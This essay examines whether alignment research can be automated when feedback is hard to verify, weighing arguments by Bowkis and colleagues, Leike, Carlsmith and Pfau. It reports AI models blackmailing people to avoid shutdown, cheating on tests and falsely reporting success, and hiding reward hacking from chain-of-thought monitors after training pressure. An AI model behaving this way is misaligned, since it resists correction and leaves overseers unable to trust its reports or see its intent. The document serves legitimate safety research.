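# Automating research in fields without verifiable feedback, and what alignment can learn

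## What verifiable feedback is, and why alignment research lacks it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. AI agents already do part of this work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 the company's Claude models took over writing almost all of its research code and reading most of its test transcripts. He and others hope that such systems will eventually do all alignment research, including working out how to align AI far more capable than people.

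Alignment research is hard to automate because it has little verifiable feedback, meaning a signal that researchers can use to tell, reliably and soon enough to act on, whether a result is correct. Historians, macroeconomists, philosophers and many others have the same problem but have still learned things. They compare lines of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons, commit to predictions before the results come in, test methods on cases where they already know the answer, question experts by a fixed procedure, or have rivals design a test together. Whether any of these methods could guide or check an AI system doing alignment research is an open question.

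Mathematics had a very clear case of verifiable feedback in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The maintainers had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that its final theorem is exactly that hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in his own check all 175,187 files compiled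 and a second checker found no error in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the results depend. None of these checks required anyone to follow the argument, and Rubinstein's readable account of it was still an incomplete 265-page draft.

No comparable check exists for the claim that a new AI model is safe, because no program can take the model as input and determine how it will behave once people rely on it. A developer can instead produce an overall safety assessment, which *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as an estimate, based on the evidence, of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Somebody has to judge which experiments to include in that estimate, how much each one bears on the question and how much they overlap. Two competent teams could reach different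 estimates from the same evidence, and they would have no program to check which estimate was better.

### Five properties of feedback

Feedback varies in whether an answer exists at all, how soon it arrives, how much it costs, how noisy it is, and whether it is safe to obtain. Fields differ on each of these separately, and the remedies differ too. Researchers can reduce noise by repeating a trial, and can handle delay by waiting or sometimes by using a faster proxy. None of these helps when the first trial could do irreversible harm.

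| Field | Does an answer exist? | How soon? | Cost | Noise | Safe to obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | Low for a game, high for a single move | Yes |
| Mathematics, using Lean | Yes, for a given proof | Hours to days | Computing time and the labour of formalising | Almost none | Yes |
| Drug trials | Yes | Years | Very high | High, but large samples reduce it | Partly, by stages |
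| Macroeconomics | Yes, but the alternative history stays unseen | Months to years | High | Very high | Often not |
| History | Usually, though the evidence may be gone | When a source turns up, or never | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
| Philosophy | Disputed for many questions | No outside answer arrives | Low | Experts go on disagreeing | Yes |
| Alignment of present models | Yes, for a given behaviour | Hours to weeks | Low to moderate | Moderate, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test | Mostly |
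| Alignment of far more capable models | Yes | After deployment | Possibly catastrophic | Unknown | No |

These placements are rough. Chess belongs at the top because the result of a game is beyond dispute and a computer can play millions of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists wins and losses, along with proof checking and software tests, among the signals developers can use to train a model automatically. Drug trials are slow, expensive and noisy, but they work fairly well because investigators randomise, enrol many patients, and move from cells to animals to a few volunteers before they treat large groups. Feedback is worse in macroeconomics, because a central bank that raises interest rates can't observe what would have happened that year if it had left them alone, and it can hardly cause a recession as an experiment.

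Even in mathematics, a person has to check that the formal statement says what was intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so setting a, b and c to 0 makes the statement false. The computer still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Of roughly 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had carefully vetted the formal statement as part of the library. Making sure that what one has checked is what one wanted to know is usually a small part of the work in mathematics, but it is a very large part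 in alignment.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

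The distinction concerns the criteria, so it does not fully match the five properties. "What will copper cost in ten years?" is a crisp question, but checking the answer takes ten years. Some fuzzy tasks can still be supervised well. Nobody can write down the rule for telling whether a photograph contains a bus, but people judge it correctly, and their labels are good enough to train a model. Supervision is harder when human judgement is also systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, and they include the two tasks central to any safety assessment: working out what a test result implies about the property of interest, and combining many results whose errors may be correlated.

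Bowkis and colleagues also argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether the model will take harmful actions once deployed, but nobody can measure that directly, so the team relies on proxies. It tests the model's honesty, looks at its internal activity, or tries a technique on a weaker system. Each proxy may yield a precise number, but researchers still have to judge what that number implies about the deployed system. Producing the number also takes judgement. For example, an AI agent that searches for ways to make another model misbehave must choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might bring them out, and decide whether an ambiguous transcript counts. This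 reliance on judgement is partly why Bowkis and colleagues expect automated alignment research to contain errors that nobody notices.

### Three kinds of domain

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts whole domains by how people evaluate work in them, whereas "crisp" and "fuzzy" describe single tasks.

He calls the easiest "number go up". One quantitative measure settles whether the work succeeded, as when a lab tracks how well a model predicts internet text. Alignment has some such numbers. One comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more able than themselves. Suppose the weak supervisor scores w, and the strong model scores s when it learns from correct labels and m when it learns from the supervisor's labels. The "performance gap recovered"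 is then (m − w)/(s − w). A value of 0 means that the strong model only matched its supervisor, and 1 means that it did as well as it would have with correct labels. AI agents can improve such numbers on their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents reduced ten measurable failures, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 people with at least a year of technical safety experience. According to the paper, its measures are "only proxies for deployment misalignment", and nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

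Feedback in normal science is fuzzier. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well conducted, whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, and what it predicts next. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering such questions, and he credits constant contact with experiment and formal methods such as mathematics. Fields with too little of either tend to struggle, such as neuroscience, which has limited access to the living brain, and economics, which has few controlled experiments. Much alignment research is normal science. Carlsmith's examples include the finding by Betley and colleagues that a language model fine-tuned on insecure code became notably misaligned. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, vary the training data and test rival explanations. They can work at the speed of computers and have full access to the model's internals, so in these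 respects they are better placed than most biologists.

The remaining category is conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism. The category is defined by how people can check the work, not by how much insight it took. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because astronomers could test its predictions. Examples in alignment include attempts to define agency precisely, the 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risks from learned optimisation (the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own), and overall strategies for safety. People's record is weaker here, as long-running disagreements in philosophy suggest, though Carlsmith points out that philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true.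 That agreement offers some reassurance about getting AI to do good conceptual work, but less about whether its conclusions would be right.

A question can move between these groups. Researchers argued for years about deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well only because it is in training, and they can now study part of it with experiments. But an overall safety assessment stays at least partly conceptual even if every study in it is normal science, because someone still has to combine the results into one judgment.

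### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which considers who made it and how. People often rely on the second when they cannot check the work directly. A physicist can examine the claims in a string theory textbook, but most other people look at the authors' reputations and whether the book was peer reviewed. In practice, people combine the two. A detective believes an alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent one that good, so the same alibi would be weaker evidence if it came from a cleverer suspect.

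The Lean certificate let the communities judge the proof almost entirely by the output, so it made no difference whether it came from a great mathematician, a crank or a language model. They even ran their checks on an inert export of the proof, in case the source files contained malicious code. Evaluating conceptual alignment research relies heavily on trust in the author. Readers of a colleague's paper on AI strategy rely on believing that she was trying to get it right, and they have much less evidence that an AI was trying to do so.

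To get more verifiable feedback, Carlsmith proposes studying how models generalise. If people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result as evidence about how it will do on level 3. He would also use tools for inspecting a model's reasoning and motives. The approach seems sensible, but both kinds of evidence come from alignment research, so how far to trust an AI's alignment work depends on how well earlier alignment work has gone.

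### Why training favours crisp work

Developers can train a model only on a signal that they can compute. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a question, a program compares the answer with a reference, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the kind of response that earned a reward more likely. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's preferences between pairs of responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and use its score as the reward. Both methods typically look for the model π that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where r is the reward that the program or reward model gives to response y to prompt x, π₀ is a reference version of the model, and the KL term, weighted by β, penalises differences from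 π₀.

A program that checks answers is cheap to run, can run continuously and makes few mistakes, so it is unsurprising that mathematics and coding have moved fastest. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of both methods, warns that verifiable rewards can be rare and usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality". Signs of the resulting unevenness appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful; the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to what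 an automated alignment researcher would have to do. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to train models on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and does not really know why.

Benchmarks may hide part of the gap. *benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post, points out that tasks with a score that is easy to optimise are convenient for both testing and training models, so benchmarks will tend to overstate general ability. The post describes its evidence, that models seem to do worse when people grade them by hand, as anecdotal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes some of the bad behaviour of current models mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

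Models can also learn skills that a program can't mark, provided the training signal is decent. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained one small model in several ways, using the same optimiser and 5,000 prompts each time. Training on mathematics problems with an automatic checker raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 79.8. Training on chat prompts with a reward model, which was never given a correct answer, raised it to 79.2. On a test of open-ended conversation, the checker raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, and the reward model raised it to 61.2. A comparison model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts reached only 30.3. But conversation is a relatively easy case, because people can recognise a helpful answer. On a task that is hard to supervise, the reward model would learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement.

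### Tests too dangerous to run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Griffin (2026) argues that alignment may be distinctively difficult because its feedback is hard to get safely. In many fields, researchers trade off the directness of feedback against its safety. Testing a new drug by giving it to everyone would be very informative, but some patients might die. Researchers can safely test the drug on cells in a petri dish, though they may learn little about its effects on patients.

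Griffin thinks capabilities research has a comfortable path between such extremes. A developer who wants an economically productive AI could reward it for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company by any legal means. Each step measures productivity more directly and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and even at the last step a reckless company could fail several times and learn from it. Fuzzy tasks also get some feedback, because they affect something a company can measure. A document on company culture is hard to judge, but profits eventually provide some evidence of its quality, just as benchmark scores eventually provide some evidence of whether a research idea was worth trying. Griffin claims only that measuring the improvement is safe, not that building more capable AI is safe.

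The direct test of alignment is to deploy the system, but nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, see what it does to the world, and fix the fault in the next version. The safe proxies are also suspect, especially the obvious one of rewarding an AI for research that looks good to human evaluators. Griffin concludes that if this asymmetry lasts while AI systems speed up the development of their successors, automated alignment could fail to solve the problem in time, even if it is solvable in principle.

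A good reply is that no field trains its researchers on its final goal. Nobody can train on whether a treatment cures Alzheimer's disease, because the answer takes too many years. Medical researchers learn from signals that arrive sooner, such as whether an experiment was sound, whether other people could build on it, and whether a technique did what its inventor said. Alignment researchers can get all of these signals about as easily as researchers in other fields. Only the last step, from "this works under our assumptions" to "this makes advanced AI safe", is unusually hard. Capabilities research is also messier than Griffin describes, since a team can raise its benchmark score and still end up with a model that people do not want to use. Carlsmith adds that companies want AI that can do biology and devise business strategies, which are also hard to grade. This gives them a strong incentive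 to find training methods that do not need known correct answers, and he notes that alignment researchers could use those methods too.

The reply seems right about training. An automated alignment researcher could learn to check its work, consider other explanations and design a clean experiment much as an automated biologist would, and doctoral students pick up these habits without waiting decades to see whether their theses mattered. Griffin's point holds for what happens after training. Medical researchers eventually see the final outcome. When drugs that looked promising in the dish fail in patients, pharmacologists learn which laboratory tests to distrust. Alignment researchers might not learn from the outcome that matters most which of their proxies are wrong until it is too late to use that knowledge. Carlsmith observes that a capabilities team misled by a bad result loses a training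 run and tries again, while a team misled by a flawed safety argument may not get another try.

How serious this problem is depends on how much researchers can learn about later models from present ones. They can observe the outcomes of present models, and people survive the failures. Leike recalls that an early Claude model was prone to cheating on software tests, and that most models of the period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His team responded with targeted training, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards it measured essentially zero misbehaviour of this second kind. He also calls this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce. Griffin also names how much present models reveal about later ones as a crux, along with whether capabilities will grow smoothly or in jumps. If they grow smoothly, each generation is a fairly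 direct test of the methods that people will use on the next, and developers can compare their expectations from pre-release tests with the model's later behaviour. After a large jump, they would have to rely on proxies that nobody had tried on a similar model.

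## The argument that automated alignment research would hide its own errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that automated alignment research could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI in good faith, even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. They are concerned about research that looks complete and convincing but is wrong. They set aside sabotage by the agents, as well as the case where nobody finds a way to align the next system, since the developer would then know the problem was unsolved.

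### The argument step by step

In the imagined programme, people and many copies of one AI agent work out how to align its successor and write an overall safety assessment of it. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next agent. At first the agents would improve scores, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour, while people chose the research directions and put the assessment together. Later the agents would invent the measures, propose the directions and write more and more of the assessment. People would then act roughly like a funding body that reads reports from its grant holders.

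The assessment has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in a hundred of the models given a 1% chance of scheming should turn out to scheme. The developer should deploy the model only if the assessment also shows low risk. A calibrated assessment that shows high risk is still useful, because the developer can stop, but an estimate that is wrongly low is dangerous. If the new model will itself do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research. The risk accumulates over successive assessments. If each of ten assessments had an independent 2% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 18%.

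The next premise is that producing this assessment requires fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. These include interpreting proxies, combining results, and steering the research, which means deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the work as a whole covers enough ground. Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as agents improve, because the agents will design more elaborate experiments and there will be more kinds of misbehaviour to rule out.

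Errors on these tasks can go unnoticed. Suppose researchers tend to read too much into a certain kind of honesty test. They will give high marks to reports that make the same mistake, and an agent trained on those marks will learn to make it too. The researchers will then approve the agent's reports. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. Someone can also make a mistake when combining sound results, for instance by treating studies that share an assumption as independent.

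Bowkis and colleagues cite persuasive but false proofs, overselling of unfinished work, and cheating as evidence that models already make errors in complex work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. These figures are good evidence that models may misreport their work when a task is too hard for them, but weaker evidence of errors that nobody notices, because the testers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible.

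The final premise is that alignment researchers cannot count on later work to correct these errors in time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They had time to correct the error, but a developer that deploys a misaligned system may not get a second try.

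This premise is easy to overstate. Most mistakes in alignment research never reach such a deployment, and other researchers can find them by ordinary experiments. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. The argument requires only that an error survive until the first system capable of catastrophe and influence the decision to deploy it. This narrower claim is enough to support their conclusion that agents must do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time. Training agents on human approval won't achieve this if the approval is unreliable. The remaining options are to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or to find ways of helping people judge the hard ones.

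### Why an AI's errors might be harder to find

Human researchers would also make mistakes on these tasks, so the case against automation in particular depends on the claim that reviewers would have more trouble spotting an AI's mistakes than a colleague's.

One reason to expect hidden errors is that an agent may make mistakes a human wouldn't. An agent that writes a test for scheming might save it as "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could then learn the test's purpose from the file name. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name. Reviewers can look for this mistake once they know about it, but others may be subtler. Language models can sometimes identify a text's author from faint clues, so a model might recognise a test by its style, and few reviewers would think to check for that.

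Agents would also produce far more research, so reviewers would be under pressure to read it quickly. An assessment that drew on thousands of results would contain many more pairs of results that depended on the same mistake.

Copies of one agent have the same weights and training, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If developers train several agents with one reward model, all of them may pick up its biases. The problem gets worse once agents also choose how to measure success. People invented the "performance gap recovered" measure, and agents now try to raise it. If an agent invented a measure with a subtle flaw, every later study that optimised for that measure would have the same flaw.

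Bowkis and colleagues add that an alignment solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments people cannot follow, perhaps because it uses concepts people don't have, or rules of thumb an agent learned from more data than anyone could read. This is the most speculative of their reasons, and it applies mainly to agents well beyond human ability and less to the first automated researchers.

The most important reason is probably optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 10 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones in every hundred papers, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. If training then reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 1 obvious and 9 subtle mistakes remain, and reviewers catch only 18% of them.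 The number they miss falls slightly, from 10 to about 8, so this pressure needn't make the research worse. But reviewers who used to find ten mistakes now find about two, and they could easily conclude that the agent has become five times as reliable when its mistakes have only halved.

More worryingly, training might teach an agent to make new mistakes of the kind that reviewers miss, which would increase the number of hidden errors.

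### Google's accidental penalty

Something similar happened on a small scale at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, when a model takes a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task as intended. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more frequent over the same period. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

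Hacking had probably risen, but anyone who counted only the words would have thought it had fallen by more than half. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent. If hacks increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, because the features are an indirect sign of hacking.

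Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. It's less clear that the penalty caused the increase in hack-like solutions, since training can produce more of those anyway. The run was small and no production model came out of it. The figures also don't show that the model was trying to conceal anything, because the penalty may just have made certain words rarer.

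Google could find the silent hacks by looking at the solutions, and this is the biggest difference from alignment research. Someone reviewing an agent's interpretation of an experiment may have no such second measure. The run does show how a signal of good behaviour can improve while the behaviour doesn't. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

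OpenAI researchers had seen the same pattern in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, they report that a language model was much better at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when they optimised too strongly against that reasoning, the agent kept hacking and stopped revealing its intent. This sort of pressure can also enter training by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, in at least the second incident of its kind. After such an incident, it is harder to know how far to trust a model's reasoning when it looks clean.

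### The optimistic case

Leike's case for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* is that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it well. They do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. If people could have solved the problem eventually, such a model can solve it too. Researchers will be able to understand its work because its ability is about human level and it is working in their own field. This is a good answer to the worry about incomprehensible arguments, at least for the first generation. Leike also expects the automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go.

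Leike thinks researchers can already measure progress in many areas. The metric "performance gap recovered" works for weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight (methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided) and unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get a model to use what it knows without human labels. For control, which aims to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, agents can attack the safeguards and count how many attacks succeed. Where no measure exists, researchers could write a detailed marking scheme, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

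For models that the public uses, Anthropic relies on automated auditing. One agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the target model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Fixed tests and users' impressions also suggested improvement.

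One objection is that the models had learned to recognise the tests. Leike's team found that one dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing most of the good behaviour, reducing it should have made the behaviour worse, so this is decent evidence that the improvement was mostly real. Leike acknowledges that it does not show the same audits will work on a model whose actions people can't understand. He writes that working on such a model would feel more like raising a score on a test that one can neither look at nor fully trust.

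Leike accepts that agents may lack research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone tries them. But he thinks developers can work around this by training agents on examples of good taste. He thinks they can also let agents try many ideas that a better researcher would have rejected, keep the interesting findings, and have the agents replicate those many times. A lab with thousands of agents can tolerate far more bad ideas than a doctoral student who might spend three years on one. Leike adds that decisions about taste take up only a small part of his team's time, so automating the engineering would be a large gain by itself. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers on Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

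Carlsmith worries more about automating conceptual research than empirical research, and he proposes to do it in stages. Developers would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can check fairly well by experiment. They would then use a huge amount of this automated research to improve the tools for judging conceptual work. Carlsmith argues that the builders of an AI physicist wouldn't necessarily have to do much physics themselves. He uses this comparison to answer the objection that the plan is circular because building an AI that does good conceptual research might itself require good conceptual research.

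Some of the experiments he has in mind are quite specific:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them.
- Build a simulated society, have AI systems forecast what will happen in it or what a policy would do, and run the simulation to find out.

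Automated researchers could also study, on a very large scale, how models behave in unfamiliar situations and what happens inside them. People can observe the result of each experiment, and the agents can propose experiments that people have not thought of. Finding that the tools don't work would also be useful, because it would strengthen the case for slowing down.

It is a good proposal, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend very similar experiments, including tests on finished research that is too recent for a model to have seen. They are less confident about the last step. Success on planted mistakes shows only that the tool helps people find mistakes that somebody knew how to plant. It might not generalise to mistakes that no expert has ever recognised, and people cannot check directly whether it does unless they can already judge the hard cases.

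### Pfau's reply to Leike

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute's argument, replied to Leike in a comment under the post. He too is optimistic that AI will soon speed up alignment research. But he objects that Leike asks whether a model's judgement will be good enough on average, when the bigger problem is whether anyone will notice when it is subtly wrong.

According to Pfau, people can trust science even though individual scientists often judge badly, because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the field would lose much of that protection. Leike's plan to have agents replicate interesting findings would then catch chance errors but not errors that every copy of an agent makes. Suppose that one run in five gives a wrong answer by chance, and that one study in twenty has a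 faulty design that every copy would choose again. The probability that five runs all go wrong by chance is about 1 in 3,000, but the probability of a faulty design stays at 1 in 20 however often the study is repeated. Filtering has a similar weakness if the agents that pick out the interesting findings share the tastes of the agents that produced them.

His second point is that nobody can separate the judgement from the rest of the work and check it on its own. An agent that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as how to make the code readable, what to plot, and which patterns to mention. This weakens Leike's observation that taste takes up little of his team's time, because a choice of what to plot may take ten seconds and still determine what everybody concludes from the study.

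As a partial remedy, experts could redo a random 1% of these small decisions to estimate how often the agent gets them wrong, which would keep the amount of judgement manageable. But this would measure only the errors that experts recognise when they look closely, so it would help much more with mistakes people overlook from lack of time than with mistakes they would make themselves.

Pfau also expects judgement to become less reliable as models move beyond what people can do. Mathematicians have written many explanations of proofs, and programmers have written plenty of well-organised code, so models can learn from these examples what good work looks like. When a model goes beyond such examples, what it explains and emphasises will depend more on people's preferences between outputs that they only partly understand. The Riemann proof, which computers certified before anyone had finished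 a readable account of it, is an early sign of this.

Pfau's first two points seem strong, and they hold even if every agent is honest and as able as a good human researcher. How much they matter depends on facts researchers can measure, especially how often different models make the same mistake. The third point is more of a forecast. Developers may find better training signals than preferences, and a model that explains familiar proofs well may also explain unfamiliar ones well.

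### Whether anyone can check that nothing is missing

In a debate in the comments under Carlsmith's essay, one commenter described a related difficulty. He had found that some sources say nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, while others say about 10. He thought the lower figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it leaves by reabsorption, when most of it diffuses away. Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements for years, get the same two numbers, and decide that biology is complicated. It takes conceptual thought to notice that one experiment doesn't measure what the experimenters think it measures. The commenter suspected that some empirical alignment studies have the same fault.

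Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science is full of such thinking, but said this doesn't make it conceptual research in his sense, because once somebody suggests that the chemical diffuses away, biologists can test the idea. So if agents produce ideas that people can check, people can reward the good ones.

The commenter answered that this works only when the AI reviewer finds a problem. If it reports that a paper has overlooked something, a person can usually check, but if it reports that the paper looks fine, nobody can verify that nothing is missing. He said he already had this trouble with language models, which sometimes praised an analysis without mentioning a basic confusion in it.

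Carlsmith was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than other fields, and he saw this as a general problem of getting good suggestions out of AI. A company that asks a model for a better neural network design can test the proposal, but can't be sure that the model has proposed the best idea it could have found. Another participant suggested that the AI might not need to raise every consideration. It might be enough if it raised those it already understood well, or if it overlooked little more than human researchers do.

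Carlsmith is probably right that the difficulty is common to many fields, and the lower standard is sensible for most research. But missing ideas matter more in a safety assessment. A company that overlooks a better network design still has a working product. An assessment that puts the risk of scheming at 1% depends on the researchers having considered every serious way the model could be scheming, which is the kind of claim the commenter said nobody could verify. Matching human researchers would also offer little reassurance if they would have missed the same possibility.

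### Where the two sides part

Both sides want to automate much of alignment research, and both think a mistaken safety assessment could be disastrous. They disagree about five premises. Each premise suggests a test for any practice that alignment researchers might borrow from another field.

| Premise in dispute | Bowkis and colleagues, and Pfau | Leike and Carlsmith | Test for a borrowed practice |
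|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can find the serious errors in work they are able to read | Often false, because training leaves the errors they miss | Mostly true of empirical work by agents near human level | Does it catch errors and omissions that competent reviewers had let through? |
| Repeated checks fail separately | False if similar models do the checking | True enough for replication and filtering to help, in Leike's view | Would it go wrong for different reasons from the work it checks? |
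| People can isolate the judgement in a research task | False, because routine work is full of it | Leike's remedies assume that this is largely true | Does it reach the small choices inside routine work? |
| Tools that work where people know the answer also work where they don't | Unproven, and hard to confirm | Likely enough to build on, in Carlsmith's view | Has it worked on cases that resemble the real one? |
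| Serious mistakes will come to light in time | Possibly false, since one deployment could be catastrophic | More likely if models improve gradually, as Leike expects | Does it give an answer before the decision to deploy? |

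## How well fields with weak feedback correct themselves

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that later research would correct the errors in a safety assessment before a developer acted on it. Other fields offer some evidence. Over the past fifteen years, researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies, had many teams analyse the same data, and sent the same papers to separate committees. In the social sciences, about half of the positive findings they tried to repeat did not hold up, and the first attempt usually came years after publication.

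A field corrects itself when its own members find false claims and stop relying on them. This requires some of the people who check a claim to be independent of those who made it, because researchers with the same training and assumptions tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Checkers also need some reward for finding errors, since the work is slow and can make enemies. And they need evidence that could contradict the claim, because nobody has a reason to abandon a theory that fits every possible result. A drug trial, for example, can contradict a theory of how the drug lowers blood pressure.

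### Repeating the study

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports repeats of 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Each replication team chose from a small batch of articles, which limited its freedom to pick easy targets. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original authors to criticise their plans, and registered the plans publicly before running the studies.

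Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have replicated, but only 35 did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. In cognitive psychology 50% of effects replicated, compared with 25% in social psychology.

Much of the shrinkage probably comes from how journals select results. A study with 54 participants, roughly the median here, needs a correlation of about 0.27 to count as statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, every study of that size that finds a significant positive effect will overstate it, while studies with more accurate estimates will tend to stay unpublished. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the same would happen in a lab that let agents run thousands of small experiments and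 kept the striking results. Leike's plan to have agents replicate such results would remove this particular bias if they used fresh data and reported every outcome.

The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience and expertise of the original team, which made little difference. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. When the original p-value was below 0.001, 20 of 32 findings replicated, compared with 2 of 11 when it was above 0.04. This counts against judging research by its author's reputation, which Carlsmith says people often do when they can't check the work.

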